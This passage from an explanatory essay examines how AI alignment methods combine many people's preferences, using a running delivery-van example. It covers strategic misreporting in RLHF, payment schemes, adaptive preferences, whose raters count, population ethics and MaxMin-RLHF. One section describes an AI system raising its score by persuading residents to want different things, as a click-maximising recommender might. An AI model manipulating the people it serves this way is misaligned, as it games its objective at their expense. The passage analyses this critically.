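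The proof also assumes that the median weight is close to the average weight once there are enough labellers. That is reasonable if people's weights are spread evenly on both sides of the average. But suppose 90% of people put a weight of +0.1 on a feature and the other 10% put −2 on it. The average is −0.11 and the median is +0.1, however many people are asked. The algorithm then turns the feature all the way up, although turning it all the way down would give a higher total. People like the ten on the busy street lose out again, even though everyone has reported honestly.

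### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more hopeful result about honesty. In their model, an AI system faces many questions with two possible answers each, and a person's welfare adds up over the questions. They prove that people gain nothing by misreporting their preferences if the system holds a separate vote on each question and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Each vote affects only one question, so a person can't do better than vote for the answer they prefer. Majority voting meets this condition, and so does following a person chosen at random for each question, which gives everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship.

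They also explain that every strategyproof rule in effect gives each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, and then gives them their favourite item from it. In the vote on van numbers, when the other four residents report 10, 20, 30 and 50, Ann can get any number from 20 to 30 by choosing her report. She wants 40, so the median gives her 30.

Majority voting can be strategyproof, even though Gibbard's theorem seems to leave only random dictatorship, because the theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. When each person's welfare is a sum over separate questions, many orders are impossible. With two yes-or-no questions, for example, there are four possible outcomes. If Ann's favourite is yes to both, then no to both must be her least favourite. Nobody can rank yes-yes first and no-no second, and the theorem's proof relies on rankings like that.

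Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, but their impossibility proof gives each option its own feature, so any ranking is possible. The parcel locker is a single decision with many possible answers. The researchers' median algorithm avoids the problem much as voting on separate questions does, by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently. Neither approach fits a chatbot very well, because a chatbot can answer a single prompt in countless ways.

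The two papers also reach different results about how bad random dictatorship can be, because they set zero utility at different points. If nobody's utility can fall below zero, random dictatorship with equal chances always achieves at least 1/k of the best total. Each person has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, which is worth at least as much to them as the best shared option. Random dictatorship can therefore reach the limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship's worst-case loss has no such limit, because they set zero at the result of a coin toss, and people can do worse than that.

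The share of the best total that random dictatorship achieves depends on where zero is set. In the earlier case, 90 people prefer one answer by 0.1 points and ten prefer the other by 2. Measured from each person's less preferred answer, the best total is 20, and random dictatorship gets 10.1, or about half. Measured from a coin toss between the two answers, the best total is +5.5, and random dictatorship gets −4.4. In the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best total.

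### When ordinary RLHF is honest

Wojtowicz and colleagues also apply their result to RLHF that pools everyone's choices. They prove that if the questions have the same mix in use as in training, the trained model gives each person the same expected welfare as a system that answers every question by copying a randomly drawn labeller's choice. If labellers never make mistakes, a choice shows only which answer someone prefers, so nobody can exaggerate. Pooled RLHF then approaches a vote on each question, which is strategyproof.

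This is consistent with the Borda example, where most users gained by lying about B and C. The system there used the reward to pick one of three answers, so a lie about B and C could help A. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a choice between B and C matters only when the system has to decide between those two.

When people make mistakes, they can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ann slightly prefers one answer and honestly picks it 60% of the time. If she picks it every time, the trained model gives it more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this case a labeller can always gain by choosing as if their preferences were stronger, and that however much they exaggerate, they could gain more by exaggerating further. The gain is small if labellers were already nearly certain of their choices.

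It is odd to call this lying, because Ann could have the same effect by reading both answers carefully and never picking the wrong one by accident. Kleine Buening and colleagues noticed the difficulty and defined misreporting as choosing according to false preferences, so that correcting one's own random mistakes wouldn't count as manipulation.

Error-free choices keep people honest only because those choices can't show how much anything matters to the person choosing. This leaves the ten people on the busy street worse off.

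### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make people honest about both what they prefer and how much they care. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies groups that each report a reward model, which the developer combines to maximise total welfare. Without payments, under conditions the paper describes as highly likely to hold, a group can always do better by misreporting. It can understate how much it likes one answer so that the system gives its preferred answers more often.

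The best-known solution comes from the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Everyone reports what each plan is worth to them in money, and the system picks the plan with the highest total. Each person then pays for the harm their report does to everyone else, which is the difference between

- the highest total that the others could have had without that person, and
- the total that the others get from the plan the system picks.

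Suppose a point is worth $1 to every resident. If everyone is honest, option A wins and nobody pays, because no single report changes the result. Now suppose Ann, one of the ten, says she would lose $33 under A instead of $12. A's total falls to $39, so B wins with $40. The other 99 residents would have had a total of $72 under A but have $45 under B, so Ann pays the $27 difference. She gains only $7 from the change, so the lie leaves her $20 worse off.

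This works in general because the payment makes Ann's interest the same as the group's. Apart from an amount she can't affect, she ends up with her own true gain plus everyone else's reported gains. She therefore wants the system to pick the plan that makes this total highest, and it does so if she reports her own gain truthfully.

Groups can still cheat. Suppose each of the ten claims to lose $100 under A and $50 under B. The system picks C, and it would still pick C if any one of them had not taken part. No single person changed the result, so nobody pays anything.

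Payments encourage people to be honest about what a plan is worth to them in dollars, but a sum of dollars gives the rich more influence than the poor, even when everyone is honest. Someone might also need $500 to make up for the noise from a plan but have only $50 to spend on stopping it. The proof that honesty is each person's best strategy assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever happens, and that everyone can afford the charge.

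Where economists don't know the best way to set payments, researchers sometimes train a neural network to choose both the outcome and the charges. They penalise it for "regret", the most that anyone could gain by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the search for the most profitable lie can miss it, so a rule that seems to have low regret during training may fail later when a better search finds a more profitable lie.

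Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical". Hao and Duan also avoid payments, and instead give more influence to workers whose earlier reports proved accurate. In their example, a navigation service asks drivers about traffic and later checks the answers against road sensors. They prove that workers then have no reason to lie, and that the system learns which workers to trust. This method could have caught the man in Maryland who was lying about wrecks, but it can't check whether Ann really loses 12 points, because no sensor measures that.

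*Users as Annotators* (2025) studies ordinary anonymous users, whom a company can't easily test or hold to a contract. It has two models, one known to be better, answer the same question, and treats users who prefer the better model's answers as more reliable. This may identify people who click at random, but it would also rate anyone who sincerely prefers the other model's style as less reliable.

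### Honest answers that mislead

People can also give misleading answers without meaning to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. The paper also found that removing the people with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A rule that rewards honesty can't fix this, because these people weren't hiding a true preference.

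Other people's preferences are real but shaped by hardship. Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people who have been poor for a long time often learn to want only what seems possible and to enjoy what little they have. A sum of their reported satisfaction overstates how well off they are. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

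Suppose the delivery system can send the vans down either of two streets, each with ten residents. The traffic would do the same damage to sleep and health on both. On the quiet street, each resident says they would lose 12 points. On the noisy street, residents have lived with traffic for twenty years, and each says they would lose 6. The quiet street scores 180 − 120 = +60 and the noisy one scores 180 − 60 = +120, so the system sends the vans to the people who have already had the most traffic. Everyone told the truth as they saw it, so using medians or payments to keep people honest wouldn't change this.

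Whether the system should correct the second street's answers depends on what utility measures. If it measures what people want, there may be nothing to correct. Many people with disabilities say their lives are good, and it would be insulting to treat this as a mistake just because others expect them to be miserable. If utility measures how well someone's life goes, records of sleep and health can show that the second street is losing as much as the first. But then someone other than the residents has to decide how much a lost hour of sleep matters.

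### Changing what people want

The delivery system could also change people's preferences on purpose. Suppose it can combine option A with messages that persuade the ten to feel proud of living on a busy street. They then mind the traffic only a little and lose 2 points each instead of 12, so the total rises from +60 to 180 − 20 = +160. The system could raise the total even more if it instead made the neighbours obsessed with fast delivery. If each of them valued option A at 20 points instead of 2, the total would be 1,800 − 120 = +1,680.

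Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that something similar can happen on social media, where a recommender trained to maximize clicks can do better by making people's tastes more predictable than by serving the tastes they already have. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if changing people raises the score and the system is able to do it, a strong enough search is likely to find a way.

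The formula for the weighted sum leaves open whether to use people's utilities from before the change or after it. If the system uses the earlier utilities, the messages don't raise the plan's score, which stays at +60, or is lower if the ten would have hated being manipulated. Always using the earlier utilities creates another problem, because people also change for good reasons. A resident who liked late deliveries may have a baby and start to care about quiet evenings, and a system that used the old preferences would keep sending vans at ten at night.

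A stricter rule would approve a plan only if it scores well by both the old preferences and the new ones. This would block the messages about the busy street whenever option B or no change would have suited the old preferences better. It could also block a music course for someone who doesn't yet care about music but would come to love it. Another approach is to ask people beforehand which influences they accept. A smoker may welcome messages that make cigarettes less appealing, and the ten could refuse the ones about traffic, but only if they knew about them before the system sent them.

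## Who is counted

Even if everyone reports honestly, the result depends on who is surveyed. Suppose 20 children walk along the busy street to school. The delivery company surveyed only adults, so the children aren't among the hundred residents. Each child would lose 4 points under option A and 1 point under option B.

| | A: one street | B: shared routes | C: no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
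| 100 residents | +60 | +40 | 0 |
| 20 schoolchildren | −80 | −20 | 0 |
| Everyone | −20 | +20 | 0 |

When the children are added to the list, B replaces A, even though nobody's utility has changed and every weight is still 1. Leaving a child off the list has the same effect as giving that child a weight of 0, so whoever draws up the list is already setting weights.

### Why a vote can't settle it

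In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) says that someone has "standing" if the system takes their values into account. Baum argues that designers have to decide who has standing before the system starts. They can't leave the decision to the people the system serves, because they would first have to choose which people to ask. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

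Suppose the hundred residents vote on whether to count the children. Counting them would replace A with B, which lowers the utility of each of the 90 neighbours by a point, so the neighbours vote no and win 90 to 10. Adding up the residents' utilities gives the same result, with a total of 60 under A and 40 under B. But if the children are already on the list, the total is −20 under A and +20 under B, so keeping them on gives the higher total. Whichever list is used, switching to the option chosen with a different list cannot raise the first list's total.

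A designer can still have good reasons for preferring one list. A common principle is to count everyone the decision affects, which would include the children. A system that learns only from its users doesn't follow this principle. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from the people inside it. Driving faster shortens their trip but creates extra pollution for everyone else. One study he cites found that the way engineers program such a car can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13%.

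Designers may also want to exclude some people, such as serial killers. Baum warns that ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed dramatically over time, so today's may be wrong too. Harsanyi proposed ignoring malicious preferences but still counting the people who hold them, which at least avoids judging a whole person.

### The people behind a chatbot

For chatbots, hiring decisions have often determined whose interests are counted. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label the data for InstructGPT. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) mentions Kenyan workers who earned a dollar an hour for rating answers. It also describes a newer approach, in which a company writes down how its model should behave, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. OpenAI's collective alignment project asks members of the public how models should behave. But models commonly fail to follow their constitutions,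 so a person who influences the document may have little influence on the model.

Companies can also learn from users' ratings. This leaves out anyone who is affected by a chatbot but doesn't use it, and it gives more influence to people who rate more often. If training treats every label alike, and person i supplies mi labels, that person's weight is

mi / (m1 + m2 + ... + mn)

Suppose the delivery company asks residents to score the plans each time they receive a parcel. The neighbours order more, so each of them answers three times, while each of the ten people on the busy street answers once. A's total becomes 540 − 120 = +420 and B's becomes 270 − 50 = +220. With equal weights, B would score higher than A if each of the ten lost more than 14 points under A. With the neighbours counted three times, each of the ten would have to lose more than 32. Nobody at the company chose these weights,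 and they don't appear anywhere in the software.

If the company knows who supplied each label, it can count people equally by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels that person supplied. It can also correct for groups that supply too few labels. If Spanish speakers make up 20% of users but supply 5% of the labels, counting each of their labels 4.75 times restores their share. But if only two contractors supplied that 5%, those two people represent a fifth of all users. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model always has to generalise from the people who gave feedback to a wider population.

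### Whose views the models match

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of people. They found that models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. A year later, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave in conversations with chatbots. It links each rating to the person who gave it.

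In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) made a much larger comparison with recent models. They asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They asked each question 20 times and used the model's most common answer. A model that chose 3 on a five-point scale when a person chose 4 scored 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for that question. On the questions that every model answered, the models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

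The models matched richer, more educated and more Western Europeans better than others. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in scores as the 15 social characteristics the researchers studied, such as income, education and religion. Together they explained considerably more than either did alone, so a company that balances its annotators only by country would miss many of the differences. The researchers' own weights corrected for groups that were less likely to answer the survey within each country, but didn't give larger countries more weight. If two countries supply the same number of respondents and one has ten times the population, each person in the larger country counts a tenth as much.

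*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studied reward models instead of finished chatbots and found that they best matched a very different group: people in the American South who had less formal education. Elle had seven open reward models from 2023 score every possible answer to 493 questions from American polls, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with how 60 groups had answered. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups similarly. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For income groups it was 0.91.

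The two studies cover different models, countries and questions, so they don't contradict each other. The method may also explain part of Elle's result. If a reward model's scores for two answers differ by only 0.1, converting them to percentages gives a split of about 52% to 48%. That is close to the opinions of any evenly divided group, whatever the reward model has learned.

A close match also doesn't show that a group had a large weight in training, because a model can pick up opinions from books and websites before anyone rates its answers.

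### Changing the raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the raters and kept everything else the same to find out what the raters contribute. Their 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers estimated that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

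The researchers then trained seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives raised the score for emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on ratings from White instead of Black raters raised it by 4.6.

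How they handled disagreements between raters mattered more. Compared with the original models, training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points. Averaging the ratings of each answer cut it by 22.9, taking a majority vote by 15.8, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 3.9. Keeping only unanimous ratings may have done badly partly because it discards most of the data. Lost data is a less convincing explanation for the majority vote's result, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as using every rating.

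These scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If its toxicity scores are closer to women's judgments than to men's, training on women's ratings will look like an improvement for that reason alone. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters changes a model, but not whose ratings are better. Agreement within each group on what was toxic ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is a reason not to let a few people represent their group.

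### Speaking for those who can't answer

Some of those affected can't fill in a survey, so somebody has to answer for them. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks leaving children out may not matter much if their parents are counted, because parents care so much about them.

Suppose 20 of the 90 neighbours are each the parent of one of the schoolchildren, and only adults count. If each parent would give up c points to save their child one point, A's total is 60 − 80c and B's is 40 − 20c, so B wins once c is above one third. If parents care about their children as much as about themselves, c is 1 and the totals match those in the table. Parents can therefore be good proxies, but a child whose parents are neglectful or didn't get the survey has no such proxy.

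Future people have no one close to them whom a designer could ask about their interests. A designer could ask people today how much they care about the future, but Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates of the annual discount rate range from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a loss a hundred years from now counts about 490 times as much as the same loss today. At 5%, it counts less than a hundredth as much, and at an infinite rate it doesn't count at all. The choice of survey method could therefore decide whether a system prepares for the distant future or ignores it.

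Researchers can observe animals' behaviour and scan their brains, but they have to guess what it is like to be a cow or a frog. A bad guess can change whether the total comes out positive or negative. Suppose a robot manages a barn with 1,000 hens, and a new schedule would give each of ten farm workers 3 points. If an expert estimates that each hen would lose a tenth of a point, the total is 30 − 100 = −70. If the estimate is a hundredth of a point, the total is 30 − 10 = +20. Any error in the estimate is multiplied by a thousand because the same figure is used for every hen, whereas random errors would largely cancel out if a thousand people each reported their own loss.

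A language model could also serve as a proxy for people whom nobody surveyed. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as proxies, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. With no hint about the country, GPT-5.4's answers differed from people's real ones by an average of about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to answer as if it came from that country reduced the difference to 0.31, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer reduced it to 0.27. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, even asking for a prediction only reduced the difference from 0.31 to 0.29.

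Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because each model gave one answer where the population had given many. If 62% of people answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes still doesn't represent the other 38%. A proxy that always gives its group's most common answer would leave out every minority within the group.

A proxy can also become more accurate without capturing how groups differ. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that models asked to rate politeness from 0 to 1 averaged 0.38, while people averaged 0.58. Telling the models to judge as a member of a particular group tended to raise their ratings, which brought them closer to that group's. But the shift matched the direction in which the group actually differs from everyone else for only 5 of the 11 groups. Someone who checked only the overall match would think the models had learned how different groups see politeness.

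### When the system changes who exists

So far, the designer has had to decide which existing beings to count, but some decisions also change who exists. Suppose a system can create either a world of ten people with a utility of 10 each or a world of a thousand people with a utility of 0.5 each. The smaller world has the higher average utility (10 versus 0.5), while the larger has the higher total (500 versus 100).

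A system that maximises total welfare picks a larger population over a happier one whenever the larger one's total is higher. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that for any population of very happy people, there is a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living and whose total is higher. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of a trillion, and so do a hundred trillion people at 0.01, so one more person at 0.01 makes the second total higher. Parfit called the claim that the larger population is better the Repugnant Conclusion.

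The ranking now also depends on where zero is. When the same people exist under every option, subtracting a point from everybody doesn't change the ranking. Here it reverses the ranking, because the total for the ten people falls from 100 to 90 while the total for the thousand falls from 500 to −500. Zero has to mark the point at which a life is just worth living, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't locate that point, because their zero is arbitrary. A company wouldn't learn it by asking people which delivery plans they prefer, either.

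Maximising the average avoids Parfit's conclusion but gives the system a reason to get rid of people who are below the average. Under option A, the 90 neighbours are at 22, the ten people on the busy street are at 8, and the average is 20.6. If the ten move away or die, the average among those left rises to 22. The system can prevent this by continuing to count everyone who was there at the start. If the ten die and are counted at 0, the average falls to 19.8.

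Maximizing average welfare also leads to strange choices about whom to add. Suppose a thousand people have a welfare of 10, and the system must add either a million people at 9 or one person in agony at −900. Adding the million lowers the average to about 9.0, while adding the one lowers it to about 9.1. The system therefore adds the person in agony, even though the million would all have had excellent lives.

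One could instead subtract a minimum, say 1 point, from each person's score before adding the scores up. A thousand people at 0.5 then lower the total by 500, so the system no longer ranks them above ten people at 10. But adding four people at −100 lowers the total by only 404, so the system ranks creating four miserable lives above creating a thousand that are slightly worth living.

### A theorem about every ranking

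Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a cleverer formula won't solve the problem. He relies on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that every complete ranking of populations conflicts with some strong moral intuition. The simplest of the theorems Eckersley describes has four conditions, which I state here with numbers:

- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. Say that ten people at 100 are such a population.
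- Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse. So ten people at 101 together with 10,000 at 1 are at least as good as ten at 100.
- Equality is worth some loss to a few people at the top if enough people at the bottom gain. So 10,010 people at 2 are at least as good as the previous group. (If 10,000 people aren't enough, there is some larger number that is.)
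- If two populations have the same size and no inequality, the one in which everybody is better off is better. So 10,010 people at 3 are better than 10,010 at 2.

Together, the last three conditions imply that 10,010 people at 3 are better than ten at 100. If a life at 3 is barely worth living, this contradicts the first condition. The total violates the first condition because it rises at every step, from 1,000 to 30,030. The average violates the second because it drops from 100 to about 1.1 when the 10,000 newcomers are added.

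The delivery system doesn't have to compare populations, at least while nobody moves or dies because of it. But Eckersley points out that software for allocating doctors' time and laboratory tests already makes trade-offs between some patients' lifespans and others' fertility. Small decisions of this kind can also add up when a system makes many of them.

Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the theorem either. Someone who compares populations one pair at a time could easily agree with all four conditions. A reward model gives each population a single score, so its ranking can't be circular and must contradict at least one of that person's judgments.

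Mixing the total and the average stops helping once the population is large enough. Suppose a designer divides the total by eight billion and adds the average. With eight billion people scoring 10 each, both parts contribute 10 points. With eight trillion people scoring 1 each, the average contributes 1 point and the total contributes 1,000, which is almost all of the combined score.

Another response is to give up one of the conditions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has defended the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists signed a statement that an acceptable theory doesn't have to avoid it. Eckersley doesn't deny that one of the conditions may be false, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build a judgment about which one into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it.

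He would rather have the system be uncertain. It could treat some pairs of populations as impossible to rank, but it would need at least two such pairs, because three certain comparisons would determine the fourth in the wrong direction. Alternatively, the system could attach a probability to each condition. Since all four can't be true, the probabilities that they are false must add up to at least 100%, so at least one condition has a 25% chance or more of being false. For a circle of n conditions, this minimum is 1/n.

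Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could ask a person, look for an option that is clearly better, choose at random or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Asking a person is sensible if there is time. Doing nothing also has consequences, since a clinic that puts off a decision about fertility treatment affects who will be born.

### Gaining weight by killing or copying

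People can also influence the system by changing who exists. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines someone who wants an AI to follow their own moral view and kills everyone who holds a different one. An AI designed to follow the values of everyone alive would then do what the killer wants. Past killings have a similar effect. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, and that these values would have more support today if so many of the people who held them hadn't died in genocides.

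Hibbard's rule of counting the people who exist when the system starts would remove the incentive to kill opponents after the start, but not the incentive to kill them beforehand. It would also leave out everyone born later. Baum concludes that designers need a separate standard for which changes to the population are acceptable, because a rule that counts only the living doesn't count the killing of its opponents as a loss.

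Adding human supporters is slower than killing opponents, though some governments have tried to add them through policies on birth rates. A digital mind can be copied in minutes. Suppose one has standing in the neighbourhood and would lose 1 point under option A and nothing under B. One copy lowers A's total from 60 to 59. With 21 copies, A's total is 39 and B wins, though no single copy is a utility monster.

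One response is to give each original mind a single vote, which all its copies share. Twenty-one copies would then count for 1 point in total, and making more of them would gain nothing. This works well if the copies are like extra ballots from one voter, but badly if they can suffer. If a thousand copies each lose 20 points, the system records a loss of 20 instead of 20,000, so it would let all thousand suffer to spare one human a loss of 21.

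Copies also become different over time. One might spend ten years working in a hospital while another spends them playing chess, and they may end up disagreeing about nearly everything. Identical twins begin as a single embryo, and nobody thinks they should share a vote. Sharing a vote also gives each copy a reason to want the others deleted, because its own share would grow.

A rule that gives all copies of a mind a single vote is also easy to evade. An owner could change each copy a little, or train a thousand new minds on the same data, and call them all originals. Near-duplicates are harder to merge than exact ones, as with paraphrased chatbot answers. Someone would have to decide how different two minds must be before each gets its own vote.

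A designer could separate the two roles, giving copies one shared vote on how the system should work while counting each copy's welfare in full. That protects the thousand copies from neglect, but whoever creates them can again shift the total. The remaining options are to limit who may create minds with standing, or to deny created minds standing altogether. Baum says it would arguably be unjust to exclude AIs just because they would outvote humans, and compares this to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. The comparison is stronger for minds that already exist than for minds that someone would create to win a vote.

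## Other rules for combining interests

Suppose a system has three options for Ann and Ben. It can give Ann 10 points and Ben nothing, give Ben 10 points and Ann nothing, or give them 4 points each. Many people would choose the compromise, but it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. If Ann's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so at least one of the first two options scores 5 or more.

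There is an argument for using the sum here. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each person 5 points on average, and if the points are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Harsanyi's premises imply that the toss is better than a certain (4, 4). But however the coin lands, one person ends up with nothing. Someone who cares about how much each person ends up with may prefer (4, 4), and no choice of weights can express that preference.

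### Compromises that no weights can select

Engineers have the same problem when they trade cost against strength. They call an outcome efficient if any alternative that is better on one count is worse on another. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls an efficient outcome "supported" if some set of positive weights selects it, and "unsupported" if none does.

If we plot each option as a point, with Ann's utility along one axis and Ben's along the other, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last point. The weights set the line's slope. The line can touch any point on a bulge, but it passes over points in a dent, such as the compromise (4, 4) between the two lopsided options.

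*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on designing structures, states that every efficient outcome has some weights for which nothing scores higher if the set of achievable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, is convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If this set isn't convex, there may be efficient outcomes that no weights can select. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that when the whole frontier curves inwards, a weighted sum finds only its two ends.

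This also makes the choice very sensitive to the weights. Suppose Ann and Ben share a computer, and each one's utility is 10 times the square of their share, because large projects pay off disproportionately. Increasing Ann's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises her share from nothing to everything. If utility were instead 10 times the square root of the share, the frontier would bulge outwards, and the same change would raise her share only from 48% to 52%. Trying many weights doesn't guarantee a good range of options. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) warns that evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced outcomes.

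The same limit applies to one way of training a language model on several goals. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate model for each set of weights and yields supported outcomes. Training more models with new weights won't find the unsupported ones.

Repeated decisions can fill in the dents. If Ann and Ben face the same choice every day and only their averages matter, alternating gives each of them 5 points a day, which is more than 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this idea when they treat the sum, harm floors and other rules as different ways of choosing from one set of average effects on people. But as with the mixed delivery schedules earlier, the weighted sum is no higher under alternation, and with a weight of 0.501 for Ann, maximising it gives her 10 points every day.

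### Favouring the badly off

Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, can replace the sum with

W(x) = g(u1(x)) + g(u2(x)) + ... + g(un(x))

where g rises more and more slowly, as a square root does. With square roots, (4, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4 and each lopsided option scores about 3.2, so the compromise wins.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of rules, which they credit to Hervé Moulin, that connects the sum to two of its best-known rivals. In one common form, each person contributes

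u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

and a larger α means more concern for the badly off. At α = 0 this is the plain sum, and at α = 0.5 it ranks options by square roots. As α approaches 1, the ranking becomes that of the Nash product, which multiplies people's utilities. As α grows without limit, it approaches maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person.

| Rule | A: one street | B: shared routes | C: no change | Choice |
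| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2,060 | 2,040 | 2,000 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 450.4 | 451.2 | 447.2 | B |
| Nash product (100th root) | 19.88 | 20.31 | 20.00 | B |
| Maximin | 8 | 15 | 20 | C |

In the delivery example, A wins until α reaches about 0.4, B wins from there to about 3.4, and C wins above that. Somebody has to choose α, and the residents' utilities don't determine what it should be.

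Prioritarianism reduces the problems of the sum but doesn't remove them all. When the objective adds the square roots of people's points, taking all 20 of one resident's points to give everyone else a hundredth of a point raises the total only if more than about 4,000 people gain, compared with 2,000 under the plain sum. The utility monster, which always gains 100 points from a unit, gets about half of the 100 units instead of all of them.

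Designers also have to decide when the system applies g. If the system applies g to final outcomes, it picks (4, 4) over the coin toss, although Ann and Ben both prefer the toss. If it applies g to each person's expected utility, the toss scores √5 + √5, or about 4.5, so the system picks it. That choice respects what both of them want beforehand but does nothing for whoever loses the toss.

### Looking only at the worst off

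Maximin picks the option with the highest value of

W(x) = the smallest of u1(x), u2(x), ..., un(x)

John Rawls made the idea of giving absolute priority to the worst off famous, though he meant it for a society's basic institutions rather than for decisions such as routing vans. The rule prevents many small benefits from outweighing a severe harm to the worst-off person, a problem that prioritarianism only reduces. In Scanlon's example, Jones is in agony in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football broadcast. Under this rule he is rescued however many people are watching.

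Maximin can give up a very large total benefit for a very small one. Suppose 100 residents all start at 20. One plan leaves a single resident there and raises the other 99 to 40, while another raises everyone to 20.01. Maximin picks the second plan, which adds 1 point in total instead of 1,980. Maximin can also reverse the utility monster problem by giving the most resources to the person who benefits least from them. If one person needs 100 times as much of a resource as anyone else to gain a point, maximin gives that person about half of the 100 units, which brings everyone to about half a point.

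Maximin can also end in a tie. If the worst-off person lives across town and is at 3 whatever the vans do, all three delivery plans score 3. The usual fix, leximin, compares the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

Maximin still needs a common scale. It doesn't require comparing the size of people's gains and losses, but it does require comparing their utility levels to find who is worst off. Suppose the clerk who records the ten street residents' utilities adds 15 to each of them. The sum still picks A, because each option's total rises by 150. Under maximin, A now scores 22, B scores 21 and C scores 20, so the choice changes from C to A.

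A rule from engineering, related to maximin, can find the compromises that a weighted sum misses. It measures how far each person falls short of their best result, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for (10, 0) and (0, 10) and 6 for (4, 4), so the rule picks the compromise. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses a rule of this kind to recover the whole frontier in the control problems it studies by varying the weights.

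### Maximin for language models

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to chatbots. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each labeller to the one that best explains that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own labellers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

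In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. This is an easy case for the method because one review can satisfy both preferences, whereas any choice of street for the vans leaves somebody worse off.

A larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 in place of human labellers. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred a trained model's answers to the original model's. For one pair of groups, the results were:

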